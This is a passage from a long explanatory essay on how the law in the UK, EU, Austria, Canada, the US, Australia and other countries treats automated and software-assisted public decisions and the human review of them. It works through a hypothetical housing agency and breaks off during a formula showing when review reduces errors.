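The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Sargeant and colleagues describe the change as fundamental, because UK law now permits significant automated decisions by default, with safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data still face a restriction close to the old one. The housing agency could therefore automate the ordinary award, which needs only rent and income, but it would face much tighter conditions for automating hardship decisions that draw on medical evidence.

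Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the agency must give the tenant information about the decision and enable the tenant to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties apply to a significant decision when there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The phrase "in the taking of" suggests that a review after the decision does not count as such involvement.

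The Act does not define meaningful involvement. Organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and the Secretary of State can specify cases that do or do not qualify. Sargeant and colleagues applied the phrase to a lender or judge who sees a prediction with a warning that the model is uncertain. This appears to be meaningful involvement, because the person has a reason to doubt the prediction. But if the person almost always follows the prediction despite the warning, the review may be a formality. The researchers regard the question as unsettled and expect the answer to depend on government guidance.

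If the human involvement is meaningful, the Article 22C safeguards do not apply. The amended law also limits the right to meaningful information about the system's logic to decisions covered by that article. A tenant whose claim passes through an officer may therefore have fewer rights under data protection law than a tenant whose claim is decided automatically, on the assumption that the officer protects the tenant instead.

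### When the official only signs

That assumption gives agencies an incentive to add an official who does very little. Suppose the housing agency automates its hardship decisions at level 10, then assigns one officer to approve 300 recommendations in a seven-hour day. The officer has 84 seconds for each, which leaves little time to read a medical letter, and approves them all. Every tenant receives the same award as before, but on paper the system has moved from level 10 to level 5 and become decision support. The agency can now argue that Article 22C no longer applies, and a tenant who disputes this must first find out how the officer worked.

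Sargeant and colleagues identify this incentive in the UK law and propose that agencies record each review, including why the reviewer agreed or disagreed with the prediction. Such records would be more useful than a count of approvals, because an officer who never rejects a recommendation may be approving them without scrutiny or may be checking carefully and working with an accurate system. The time spent on each case and the reasons given would help an auditor tell which.

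The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both Houses, responded to this problem by setting a higher standard for the reviewer. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September after an inquiry with ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, concludes that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026). The committee wants reviewers to be well informed and independent enough to form an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available. The officer with 84 seconds per claim would not have enough time, even with formal authority to act.

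Independent judgment is harder to secure than adequate time. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgment and then compare it with the system's output from people who can no longer form that judgment without the system. Their example of the first is a judge who weighs a risk score alongside legal reasoning and knowledge of the case. Their example of the second is an intensive care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has developed from the system's predictions. A benefits officer who has only seen claims with a score attached might end up in the clinician's position, and more time or authority would not make the officer's judgment independent.

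The committee also made recommendations that depend less on the reviewer. Rijo (2026) counts 20 recommendations in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, including a dedicated AI Bill and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Organisations that deploy AI with significant effects on people would have to say so and explain what they use it for. If Parliament applied that duty to the use of AI whether or not a person makes the decision, an agency could not avoid it by having an official sign off. A duty limited to AI might still not cover the housing formula, for the same reasons that the EU's definition is hard to apply. These are still only proposals. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on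 Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### The duty to inquire

The law may already require more of an official who relies on software. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) bases this argument on *Tameside*, a 1976 decision of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Tameside's newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. It had little time to select pupils for the coming school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State judged the council unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the plan.

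The Secretary of State lost. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them. His decision was unlawful even though he had the legal power to make it and did so personally.

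Huq argues that the same duty covers decisions that AI materially influences. Reasonable inquiry would then include whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the individual case. An officer who stops a tenant's payment because of a risk score of 0.8 would need a reason to trust that score. The agency might have to know how often investigators confirm misreporting at that level, and whether the training records included tenants with irregular earnings.

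Huq acknowledges that the duty has limits. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the public authority primarily decides what to investigate and how far. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, so the authority does not have to make an inquiry just because it would have been sensible. The Court of Appeal added in 2019 that having the relevant information matters more when the authority's discretion is wider. By that reasoning, the agency would have to inquire further before following a recommendation under the hardship clause than before accepting the result of the housing formula.

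Paul Craig, an administrative lawyer whom Huq cites, doubts that this standard is strict enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority relies heavily on a system, information about that system becomes central to a rational decision. Craig's approach would give claimants a better chance in court, but a court could probably adopt Huq's sooner because it would require less change in the law.

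The Court of Appeal has already required an inquiry of this kind, though under a different duty. Sargeant and colleagues explain that in 2020 the court found South Wales Police had breached its statutory equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the facial recognition software it used was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove bias. Officers checked the software's matches before acting on them, but the court did not accept these checks as a substitute for the inquiry.

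Huq's proposal still leaves the tenant with the burden of going to court, and tenants cannot challenge an officer's reliance on a score they have never heard of. It also makes the officer's duty to understand the model depend on how much they relied on the score, which a signed refusal does not show. An officer who refused the claim because of the score would need to know much more about the model than one who read the whole file and glanced at the score.

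## The view that influence on the outcome is what counts

On this view, how much an official relies on the software matters more than who signs the decision. Two officers can sign the same refusal even though one relied on a risk score and the other barely looked at it. If officials nearly always follow the score, it effectively determines the outcome, so the view holds that the law should treat the software as an automated decision system, whoever signs the letter.

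This approach removes the incentive to add a token reviewer, because an officer who approves every recommendation does nothing to reduce the software's influence. It also covers software that settles a person's case before any official sees it. Suppose 200 people apply for a government job and a screening tool passes ten of them to a panel. The panel may interview all ten carefully and choose freely among them, but the tool has already rejected the other 190. *When Is a Decision Automated* argues that current legal definitions fail to capture the variety of systems that assist people rather than replace them.

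Officers can agree with the software without being influenced by it, however. Suppose they suspend payments to 960 of the 1,000 tenants whose risk scores are above 0.7. If officers who saw the same files without the scores would have suspended 940, the scores added only 20 suspensions, but if they would have suspended 300, the scores added 660. The rate of agreement is 96% in both cases, so to judge the software's influence, an agency needs some idea of what its officers would have done without it.

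### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled on whether a credit score could itself be an automated decision. SCHUFA, a private German company, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

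The reasoning in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) follows the three conditions in Article 22 of the GDPR:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure". The judges read this broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
2. **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden already described it as automated. The judges therefore looked at how SCHUFA produced the score and did not ask what a bank employee did with it.
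3. **The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision. The judges treated the decision as made at SCHUFA, where no person was involved, rather than later at the bank.

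The judges did so partly to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not have the information. Under the court's reading, such scoring is prohibited unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies. The judges left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether a German statute on credit scoring provided the necessary authorisation.

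The judgment does not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. The English text uses "strongly" in one paragraph and "determining role" in another, while the German text, the language of the case, uses *maßgeblich* for both. The English terms differ in meaning, because a determining factor more or less decides the outcome, while a strong factor may be one of several. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the referring court's description of the banks' behaviour and did not investigate it independently. If lenders approved a third of low-scoring applicants, a court would have to decide for itself whether they still relied strongly on the score.

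### The Austrian jobseeker scores

Austria soon had to apply the test to a public body whose staff used scores that the body itself produced. From 2016 the public employment service developed a statistical model, called AMAS, that estimated a jobseeker's chance of being employed for a certain number of days within a set period. The model used ten kinds of data, including age group, sex, education, health impairments, care responsibilities and previous career. It did not include motivation, debts, addiction or housing.

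The result placed each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. The service meant to give the most support to the middle group. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group would keep access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialised training. Advisers were to discuss the result with the jobseeker and make the final classification themselves. They were to be required to use the model from 1 January 2021.

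The data protection authority banned the system from that date unless the service found a suitable legal basis. It accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, but thought that some might simply adopt the calculated result, particularly as consultations were getting shorter. In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. It held that Article 22 did not apply because advisers had the last word, and that whether they used the system properly was separate from whether the processing was lawful.

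Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that ruling. It held that the score could be an automated decision even though advisers made the final decision, since the banks in the SCHUFA case had also done so. Training and guidelines might show that advisers would not rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established what else advisers considered, or how much weight they gave it, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back. If the score proved decisive, the employment service would need specific legal authority, and the judges saw no suitable provision in the service's own statute.

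On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service, this time after examining the advisers' role. PPC Land reports that advisers had to interview each jobseeker before classifying them and could correct the calculated result, and the software could not undo the correction. They could see an explanation of the classification and ask a colleague to check whether it was plausible. The service monitored corrections so that it could intervene if an adviser routinely accepted results. The court found that advisers were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the calculated value, and saw no indications that they would treat it as decisive despite these rules.

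Much of this evidence concerns what advisers were authorised and trained to do, whereas the SCHUFA judgment depended on what lenders actually did with low scores. The most direct evidence would be how often advisers in the pilot, which had run since late 2018, changed a classification and why. Still, given the safeguards, the ruling rests on more than the argument that a person signs the decision. An adviser who has interviewed the jobseeker knows about debts or motivation that the model leaves out, and so has an independent reason to disagree with it.

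VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) deleted the system and its data in autumn 2020, before the ruling, and lost most of an investment of about 2.5 million euros. Its head said it would not revive the project. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) nevertheless describes the ruling as supporting continued use of the system.

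A later Austrian case makes influence harder for an individual to prove. A mail-order company had looked up a customer's credit score in 2019, and the customer later asked the credit agency for the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The lower court thought it enough that such scores were a decisive factor in how companies dealt with customers. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) disagreed. It held that the lower court first had to identify an actual decision about this customer, and then determine whether the score had significantly influenced it and what effect it had. It was not enough that the score might have influenced a decision. This is difficult for customers, because they may need the information they are requesting to find out whether the score affected them.

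### Canada's directive

Canada's federal government avoids having to measure how much a system influences an official, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the main changes increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable and improved testing and monitoring.

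The directive applies to written rules and AI alike, whoever makes the final decision. In its scope guide of the same date, the Government of Canada gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Inside the directive | Outside the directive |
|---|---|
| Sorting applications by complexity, using criteria that a machine defined | Sorting applications by age or province under rules set in legislation |
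| Estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent | Calculating a cost from published prices and formulas |
| Summarising a client's information for an officer who decides eligibility | Summarising an unclassified news article for colleagues |
| A chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers | A chatbot that directs clients to government websites |
| Screening CVs to choose whom to interview | Checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field |

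A summary written for an officer can change the outcome by leaving out information, even if it recommends nothing. A test based on how often officers follow recommendations would miss this influence.

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency. It covers only systems that departments developed, bought or significantly modified after 1 April 2020. Research tools are exempt, but even a small pilot is covered if its results affect real clients.

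Once a system falls within the directive, the human role depends on the expected harm. Before using the system, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and any effects are brief and reversible. Level II decisions have moderate, short-term effects that are probably reversible. Level III decisions have high, lasting impact that is difficult to reverse, and Level IV decisions have very high, irreversible impact.

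Before the June 2025 amendments, systems at levels I and II could decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, the process had to include specific points where a person could intervene, and a person had to make the final decision. A level III system needed approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official, and a level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The government's list of the main changes in June 2025 does not include any changes to the human role.

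For example, a department might assign level II to a system that delays a small payment by two days, and let it decide without an officer. A system that stops a family's rent support could cause them to lose their home, which suggests level III or IV, so an officer would have to make the decision. Canada therefore doesn't exempt a system from regulation just because an officer signs the decision, but it still relies on that signature as a safeguard in the most serious cases.

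### How much influence is enough

Under the EU AI Act, a system's influence on decisions helps determine whether it is exempt from the rules for high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of decisions, and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, does preparatory work for an assessment, or detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions. In the last case, it must not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however little influence it has.

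In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. It applies extra safeguards to AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. This is a higher threshold than material influence. A score that changes the outcome of a few borderline cases may materially influence them without being a principal basis for decisions in general. But the test is "a" rather than "the" principal basis, so an agency cannot avoid the safeguards just by pointing to another important factor.

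The Australian privacy duty that starts on 10 December 2026 covers not only AI but any computer program that makes a decision or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one. It applies only if the program uses personal information and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The duty is light, since an organisation must describe the kinds of information and decisions in its privacy policy but need not tell each tenant that a program affected their award.

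The table below shows these differences by applying each set of rules to the same housing agency. In the first column of results, the award is paid automatically using the simple formula. In the second, an officer sees a learned model's risk score and decides whether to stop the payment.

| Rules | Automatic formula | Risk score shown to an officer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Covered | Covered if the officer relies on it strongly |
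| EU AI Act | Probably not, because a fixed formula is not AI | High-risk, because it profiles the tenant |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Probably not, for the same reason | Covered if it is a principal basis for stopping payment |
| Australian notice duty | Covered | Covered if it relates substantially and directly to the decision |
| Canadian directive | Not covered if it only applies the legislation | Covered |

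Canada's directive covers the system that informs an officer but not the one that acts alone. This is the opposite of what we would expect if coverage depended on whether a human makes the final decision.

### Does this cover every spreadsheet?

A definition that includes any software that assists a decision could apply to almost everything on an official's computer. New York City had this problem after a 2018 law created a task force on the automated decision systems used by city agencies. The law covered algorithms that assist decisions as well as those that make them, and city officials objected that this could include ordinary tools such as spreadsheets. The task force's members struggled to agree on which systems to cover, and the city never gave them a full list of the systems in use. Their November 2019 report recommended general ways to manage such systems but did not evaluate any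 particular ones.

The objection is serious, because officials who had to assess every sorted list and mail merge would have less time to examine a fraud model that can stop someone's income. But the broad definition does not explain why the city withheld a list of systems, and without one the task force could hardly test where a sensible boundary would fall.

Rashida Richardson, a legal scholar who had edited a critical shadow report on the task force, proposed a solution in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (2022). Richardson offers a long definition and a narrower one. Both cover computation that aids or replaces government decisions, judgments or policy implementation, and both refer to the stakes for people, such as their rights, safety and access to opportunities. The definitions would exclude a spreadsheet for booking meeting rooms because its effects are trivial,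 not because it is a spreadsheet.

Richardson tests the definitions on teacher evaluation systems and gang databases. A gang database may be technically little more than a list of names, but being on it can change how the police treat someone. An exemption for simple software would therefore cover some of the systems that most need scrutiny. Richardson considers exemptions separately, using email filters and accounting software as test cases.

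Canada instead excludes software that leaves no room for judgment. The Government of Canada's example is a program that limits eligibility to people aged 18 or over because a regulation clearly sets that limit. The directive also excludes automated calculations, as well as legislative rules that a system follows without replacing anyone's judgment. This exclusion answers the spreadsheet objection more directly than Richardson's definitions do, since the housing formula seriously affects tenants however simple it is.

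The weakness of Canada's exclusion is that a calculation may contain judgments that nobody noticed, such as a programmer's choice of which month's income the housing formula uses. Under the guide, the directive still applies to rules that people developed using their own judgment or discretion, so it arguably covers this formula. But an agency would have to compare the code with the legislation to discover this, and it has little reason to do so once it has classified the program as a plain calculation. A short check before granting the exclusion would take much less work than a full impact assessment.

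### Can anyone know the influence in advance?

An agency usually needs to know which rules apply before it buys or builds a system, but officials' reliance on the system develops afterwards. Canada's test is the easiest to apply early because it depends on what the system contributes rather than how often officers will follow it. Under the AI Act, a provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market, so it has to predict whether the system will materially influence decisions. The provider may know the intended use well but will know much less about a particular agency's staffing or workload.

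Some of a score's influence is predictable from the system's design. A score is likely to have more effect if the officer has little other information about the person, has little time for each case, or can accept the score with one click but must explain a rejection in writing. The Austrian service's interviews and its protection for advisers' corrections were sensible attempts to reduce reliance on the score, and a court could examine them before a nationwide launch.

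A trial can provide better evidence. The housing agency could give officers a sample of past claims and show the risk score for a randomly chosen half. If officers chose to stop payment in 45% of cases where they saw a high score and 30% of comparable cases where the score was hidden, showing a high score would have raised the rate by 15 percentage points. Using past claims would avoid harming tenants, though officers might take more care than usual because they knew someone was watching.

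Even a good trial result can become out of date. Officers may trust the score more after months without an obvious mistake, or stop reading files closely when claims increase. The directive treats a change in the population a system serves as a significant modification, but the system would not change if officers came to rely on it more. An agency could detect this growing reliance by continuing to withhold the score from a small random sample of claims and comparing the results.

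## The view that the kind of decision should settle how far to automate

On this view, an agency should look at how much discretion the law leaves in a decision before it chooses any software. It can then avoid measuring how far its officials rely on the software. The agency may fully automate a decision if the law gives only one answer to a set of facts, but if the law leaves discretion, a person must decide and software can only help.

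The argument for full automation rests on equal treatment and speed. Two tenants with the same rent and an income of 1,500 are each entitled to 400. An officer who awards one of them 450 has broken the rule, even with a kind motive, so taking officers out of the calculation removes nothing the legislature wanted. A tenant who waits six weeks for an officer to confirm the only lawful figure gains nothing from the delay.

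When a decision involves discretion, the uniformity that otherwise favours automation becomes a reason against automating, because it would remove the choice that the hardship clause leaves open. A decision may therefore need a person even if it is structured in Simon's sense.

### From the street to the system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) is the best-known account of how officials stopped making such decisions. It covers agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way. In a "street-level" bureaucracy, officials meet people and have ample discretion. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, they work through electronic forms and decision trees that leave them little discretion. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, software decides the routine cases,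 and staff design the systems, manage them, or deal with questions and objections.

Dutch student grants went through all three stages. At first, officials decided who was gifted and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused students he saw arriving by car. Computers came in the mid-1960s, initially to store records and print decisions. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected. From about 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, so the clerks' jobs began to disappear too.

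Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 they fell under criminal law, and a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider why the driver was speeding and whether it had been dangerous. The Netherlands then moved minor traffic offences into administrative law. Under the new system, cameras photographed the number plate and a central collection agency's computers sent out a fixed fine. The law no longer allowed a prosecutor to reduce the fine for a driver who showed that a traffic sign was missing.

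Bovens and Zouridis argue that law with an if/then structure is much easier to automate than law that lists interests for an official to weigh. They cite a study of expert systems in comparable agencies, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the software supported only part of the decision and officials trusted it too much. This finding favours either automating a decision fully or leaving it to human judgment, rather than mixing the two.

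The Dutch history also shows a weakness in the view. In both examples, legislation removed the discretion that stood in the way of full automation, and Bovens and Zouridis describe computers as adding to the pressure for such changes. Under a test based on current law, an agency may automate speeding fines, but the test cannot settle whether the legislature should let drivers plead that a sign was missing.

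### Four legal versions of the line

Australia's Administrative Review Council, then the government's adviser on administrative law, set out an early official version of this view in a 2004 report. *Administrative Review Council publications*, from the Attorney-General's Department, describes the report as principles for "expert computer systems used to make or assist" administrative decisions. The Council thought that systems that make decisions, rather than help a person make them, are generally suitable only for the parts of a decision that involve no discretion. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, it feared that automating discretion would fetter decision-makers' powers, produce irrational outcomes and treat relevant facts wrongly.

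According to McMillan, the Council's survey of systems that agencies used or planned included software to set tax rates and decide eligibility for family benefits. It also included software to rank defence officers for promotion and evaluate commercial tenders. Under the Council's principle, a system could set tax rates on its own but could only assist with promotions and tenders.

Australian courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. In the 2019 edition of its guide, the Commonwealth Ombudsman asked whether an agency might automate a discretion used only in a person's favour. A housing agency might, for example, disregard the income of every tenant whose home had flooded. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025) suggested that agencies wanting to automate such decisions might need to write down the circumstances in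 which the decision-maker would always be satisfied. In the March 2026 version, the Office dropped this suggestion and told agencies to seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a law that would allow automated discretion. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* describes a private member's bill, introduced on 7 September, that would prohibit automating discretionary judgements, with exceptions.

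Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, added in 2016, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". The second term covers judgments that courts review only within limits, such as the grading of an examination.

In France, how far an agency may automate depends more on the technique it uses. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council reviewed a data protection law that widened the use of algorithms as the sole basis for administrative decisions. It accepted the law because of its safeguards, including a right to appeal to an authority that may not rely on the algorithm alone. It also held that an agency must be able to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. An algorithm that can revise its own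 rules without the agency's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision.

Finland combined the two approaches in rules that took effect in May 2023. An authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The system must follow processing rules that people drew up in advance from the applicable law.

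| Source | When a system may decide alone | Line by technique |
|---|---|---|
| Australian principles, 2004 | Generally, for non-discretionary elements only | Written for expert systems |
| German section 35a | A law permits it and leaves no discretion or margin of assessment | None in the text |
| French ruling, 2018 | The agency can explain each result, and other safeguards apply | No algorithm that changes its own rules unsupervised |
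| Finnish rules, 2023 | Nothing needs individual consideration, or an official has dealt with it | People must write the rules in advance |

Australian guidance distinguishes less sharply between techniques than it did in 2004. In its 2019 guide, the Ombudsman still called "pre-set logical parameters" the key feature of automated systems, but the 2025 edition dropped that phrase. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel does not rule out AI but warns that it brings additional considerations. Germany's provision does not specify a technique, but a model that estimates the most probable answer would be hard to defend where the law requires the correct one.

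French and Finnish law set different limits. Suppose the housing agency trains a model on old claims, approves its weights and then freezes them. The model no longer revises its own rules, so the French prohibition arguably doesn't apply, although the agency would still have to explain each result in detail. The model would fail the Finnish test because nobody wrote its rules.

The German and Finnish approaches differ in how they treat the hardship clause. In Germany, the agency could not fully automate an award under that clause. In Finland, an officer could read the medical letter and set the amount of income to disregard, and the software could then calculate the award, issue the decision and order the payment without further approval. Dividing the decision this way reserves the officer's time for the part that needs it.

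Some lawyers reject discretion as the test for where AI may be used. Covilla, in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, argues that EU, US and Spanish rules do not prohibit AI in discretionary decisions, and that it can be used where the discretion involves correlations. Choosing which restaurants to inspect first might be an example, since the inspectorate wants to know which features correlate with poor hygiene. Covilla would add conditions on care, reasons and judicial review that reflect the decision's effect on the individual. Relying on correlations suits inspections better than hardship claims, because a tenant's reasons for needing help may have no counterpart in past cases.

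### Judgment in the facts and in the code

Applying a statute that leaves no discretion can still take a great deal of judgment. Suppose the housing allowance has one rate for couples and another for people who just share a flat. The law fixes the award for each, but somebody has to decide whether two adults with separate bedrooms and a joint bank account are a couple. Bovens and Zouridis give a similar example from student grants, where officials had to decide whether parents counted as unwilling to pay. Software can also settle a fact by assumption, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it averaged people's annual earnings across fortnights.

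German law shows how a legal test can miss how much thought a decision takes. Its courts usually review an authority's reading of a vague statutory term in full, because they hold that the term has one correct meaning in each case. The authority then has no margin of assessment, so section 35a does not rule out full automation, even if interpreting the term takes a lot of thought.

Programmers also exercise judgment when they turn law into code. In *Computer says "no"*, the Australian barrister Hogan-Doran (2017) lists four sources of error that the Administrative Review Council identified in applying legislation. Relevant provisions may be scattered, conditions and exceptions may combine in complicated ways, terms may be hard to interpret, and officials may misuse a discretion. Only the last disappears when the law leaves no discretion. Hogan-Doran also quotes a judge's warning that systems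 must keep old versions of the law for cases that transitional provisions still cover.

The people who write the code therefore acquire some of the power that officials used to have. Bovens and Zouridis write that designers choose definitions, settle the meaning of vague terms and decide how to connect systems. The designers of the student grants system built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected.

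Citron (2008) describes one of the worst known examples, Colorado's benefits system, in *Technological Due Process*. The state introduced it in 2004 to decide who was eligible for programmes such as food stamps and Medicaid, which pays for health care. Programmers encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. One denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. Citron argues that the programmers had in effect made new policy without the public notice and consultation that American agencies must normally give before changing a rule.

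These errors occurred in a field that, on this view, is suitable for automation. They also spread more widely than an officer's mistakes. If one housing officer uses a tenant's pay before tax when the statute means pay after tax, only that officer's claims are affected. If a programmer makes the same mistake, every tenant with pay of 1,500 before tax and 1,300 after it receives 400 a month instead of 460, which is unlawful even though they are all treated equally.

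### Publishing the rules and handling exceptions

One answer is to treat the code as legislation and let outsiders inspect it. Bovens and Zouridis propose that agencies put their electronic forms, decision trees and checklists online, so that people and interest groups can compare them with the law. They also want parliament to review the digital version of new rules before an agency uses it. With this kind of access, a welfare lawyer could have seen an asset limit in Colorado's rules for cancer patients and challenged it before the system refused anyone.

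Publishing the rules works only if someone with legal knowledge reads them, and a list of 900 errors suggests there may be a lot to read. Testing can find faults that readers miss. An agency can take past decisions that tribunals upheld, run their facts through the software, and investigate any result that differs. It can also invent cases around each threshold and exception. But a tester who shares the programmer's misreading will expect the wrong answer and pass it, so someone who did not write the rules should work out the expected results from the statute.

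A second safeguard is to send unusual cases to an official. When the Australian principles appeared, the National Welfare Rights Network objected that no "logic tree" could cover every possibility in discretionary decisions, as CIO Australia reported in *Government review finds humans better experts than software*. The network concluded that rule-based systems were unsuitable for administrative decisions. A less drastic response is to keep the systems but let officials step in. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses and a guarantee that staff will assess a person's situation on request. German law requires an authority that automates its decisions to consider significant facts that a person reports and the automated process would miss. Under Australia's 2025 drafting guidance, the law should let an official replace a system's decision with a better one.

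All of these depend on someone noticing the exception. Suppose 10,000 tenants receive 60 too little because of the tax error, and 1% complain. If officials correct only the awards of those who complain, 9,900 tenants remain underpaid. The agency has to trace each successful complaint back to the rule and recalculate the other awards. Bovens and Zouridis also suggest panels of service users, so that people's experience of individual cases leads to changes in the system.

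### Where the discretion goes

Recent studies support the claim that automation more often moves discretion than abolishes it. Putri and Syahrina (2026), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, reviewed 21 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025. Thirteen concerned welfare and public health, four employment services, two general administration, one policing, and one the courts.

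Much of the discretion moved to the people who write the rules. In the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg, staff said that software made about a third of each social assistance decision, and important choices had shifted to the design of its rules. At Estonia's unemployment insurance fund, the law was so strict that the only discretion left was in drafting it. Elsewhere, frontline officials still handled unusual cases, such as appeals and cases with conflicting records or missing data.

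Discretion also moved to people who supply the data. Employers and landlords provide information that affects awards of Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, though they may not see themselves as deciding anything. In a US child welfare system, some caseworkers changed the scores they entered to raise payments to foster carers, which was harder for a supervisor to see than an openly recorded exception.

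Putri and Syahrina conclude that the structure of decisions in each sector explains how far automation goes. Employment services were the most automated because they already sorted people into standard categories, while policing kept the most human judgment. The comparison between sectors is tentative because it includes only one study of policing and one of the courts. The pattern also varied among employment services. Portuguese advisers kept most of their discretion, partly because their system was immature and used data from 2009 and 2010.

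The employment studies also show a risk in this view. Poland's employment service scored jobseekers on matters such as why they had registered and whether they would commute long distances, and staff overrode the result in fewer than 4% of cases. Those criteria did not appear in legislation, and the service had automated a judgment about people's motives that the law had never reduced to a single answer. Agencies may automate decisions that they have made routine, even if the law left them open. A reviewer therefore needs to compare the system's rules with the statute rather than accept that the work was already standardised.

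## Whether human review changes the outcome

The Polish staff who overrode so few scores still made the final decision on every jobseeker's category. Their tool was decision support if the definition depends on who makes the final decision, but close to automated if it depends on how much the tool influences the result. The choice of definition matters most when officers catch very few of the software's mistakes, because supported and automated decisions then give people nearly the same results, and the officer's signature mainly affects which legal duties apply. Laws that reserve discretionary or high-impact decisions for a person also depend on how well review works, because they usually let software advise that person.

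### When review reduces errors

Suppose the housing agency uses a tool that recommends whether to suspend a payment, and the tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Officers review every recommendation. They overturn 30% of the wrong ones, which corrects 30 errors, and 5% of the 900 right ones, which adds 45. The agency ends up with 115 errors (70 that the officers missed and 45 that they introduced), compared with 100 if it had followed the tool every time.

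To put this generally, let *e* be the share of cases the tool gets wrong, *c* the share of its wrong outputs that reviewers overturn, and *f* the share of its right outputs that they overturn. If there are only two possible outcomes, overturning a wrong output always makes it right, and the error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review therefore reduces errors only when

e × c > (1 − e) × f

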